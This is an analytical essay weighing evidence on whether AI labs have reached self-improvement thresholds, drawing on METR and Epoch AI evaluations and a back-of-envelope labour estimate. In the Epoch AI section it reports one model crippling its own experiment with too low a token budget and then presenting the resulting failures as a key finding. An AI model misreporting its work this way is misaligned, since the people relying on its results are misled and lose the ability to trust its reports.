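The two statements are compatible if read literally. The policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can meet the threshold before any particular model does. The evidence on Mythos 5.2 also supports the card on replacing researchers. METR (2026) tested an early version in September and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

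Still, it is odd to decide model by model whether a company has doubled its pace. Each new model may add only a little to the acceleration, so the company can truthfully report in each system card that the model is not responsible for a doubling, even as the total acceleration grows. Anthropic avoided this problem in its announcement by considering overall progress.

The announcement matters because the policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to complete by the time its models reach the threshold. They include ambitious research into protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for threats. Anthropic also plans systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Commenting on the August report, Mowshowitz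 judged that Anthropic was not close to having all of these measures in place and that they would not be enough anyway.

### Real work at Epoch AI

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Epoch AI published results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. It had given models some of its regular work, such as analysing data, planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded their output by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model.

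*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the first round, both averaging 65%. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human evaluators have made similar mistakes with token budgets, but one would expect a researcher at Epoch AI to notice that so many runs had returned no answer.

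Models may earn most of their marks on the easier parts of a task, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

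These results also need careful reading. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. If evaluators remove each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model's score also rose by 17 points between October and November, which is very fast progress on work that supposedly resists automation. And Epoch AI studies AI from the outside, so its work differs from the engineering and experiments that take up much of a developer's time.

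### Easy tasks or slow impressions

One possible explanation for the gap between the benchmarks and real work is that formal tasks are easier for models because somebody has already specified the problem, supplied what the model needs and decided what counts as a good answer. For example, according to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of the FrontierMath mathematics test, yet it did not notice that it had ruined its own experiment at Epoch AI. The 17-point gap between two models that are level on Epoch AI's index suggests that such an index does not measure something important about real work. METR's estimate depends partly on a similar index, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

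The other explanation is that people's impressions are out of date. Staff form their views of a model over weeks or months, and the company may have a better model by the time it has surveyed them. Even METR's researchers, whose job is to measure AI progress, underestimated the acceleration. But impressions can also overstate progress. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, and METR's experience with developers is as much a reason to doubt that figure as to doubt February's reassuring answers.

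Cotra tries to check the 12-fold figure by working out how much help researchers would need for progress to double. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the additional growth. If they used to supply between half and two-thirds of the total, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra considers this range reasonable but widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty.

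Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, labour must then rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers need still more labour to keep the same pace as they use up the easier ideas, and Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times. This is close to what the staff report, but the agreement is only modest support for either figure. Cotra starts from METR's doubling and uses a very simple model, which would give quite different answers under somewhat different assumptions.

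A tenfold gain is also compatible with Epoch AI's results. If models did nine-tenths of a researcher's work in almost no time and left the researcher the last tenth, the researcher could get through ten times as much. The models would still fail any test that required them to do the whole job alone. For example, an Anthropic researcher can notice that a token budget is too low, fix it in a minute and keep the rest of the experiment.

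Both explanations for the gap are therefore partly right, but much of the gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. Epoch AI's results are good evidence that models cannot yet replace a research staff, but much weaker evidence against a doubling in the pace of research, which does not require a model to work unaided. The main doubt about the doubling is whether progress on well-specified tasks fairly measures overall progress, and the public evidence doesn't settle this.

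### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies set different thresholds. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set the High level for AI self-improvement at help equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level was developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A doubling of the kind that met Anthropic's threshold would fall well short of this fivefold speedup.

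Latent Space reports that at the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had been hoping for. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, but a remark at a product launch is not a formal classification. Latent Space's own testers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks and judged the model a fully capable AI engineer. That was also an impression, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's grading of the same model unless the model is much better at engineering than at research. METR's evaluation in June was more formal and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical level, but that was an earlier model.

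In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro against two critical levels in its framework, one for speeding up AI research and one for automating it, and found that the model had reached neither. The first level required progress to accelerate substantially from historical rates, but the framework gave no figure. The assessment predates nearly all of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about Google's models a year later.

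Anthropic's announcement is therefore not evidence that it is ahead of the other two. The best public comparison is METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers together, against 1.9 times for Anthropic alone. But the unreleased models helped raise Anthropic's figure, and METR had seen internal data from only one company.
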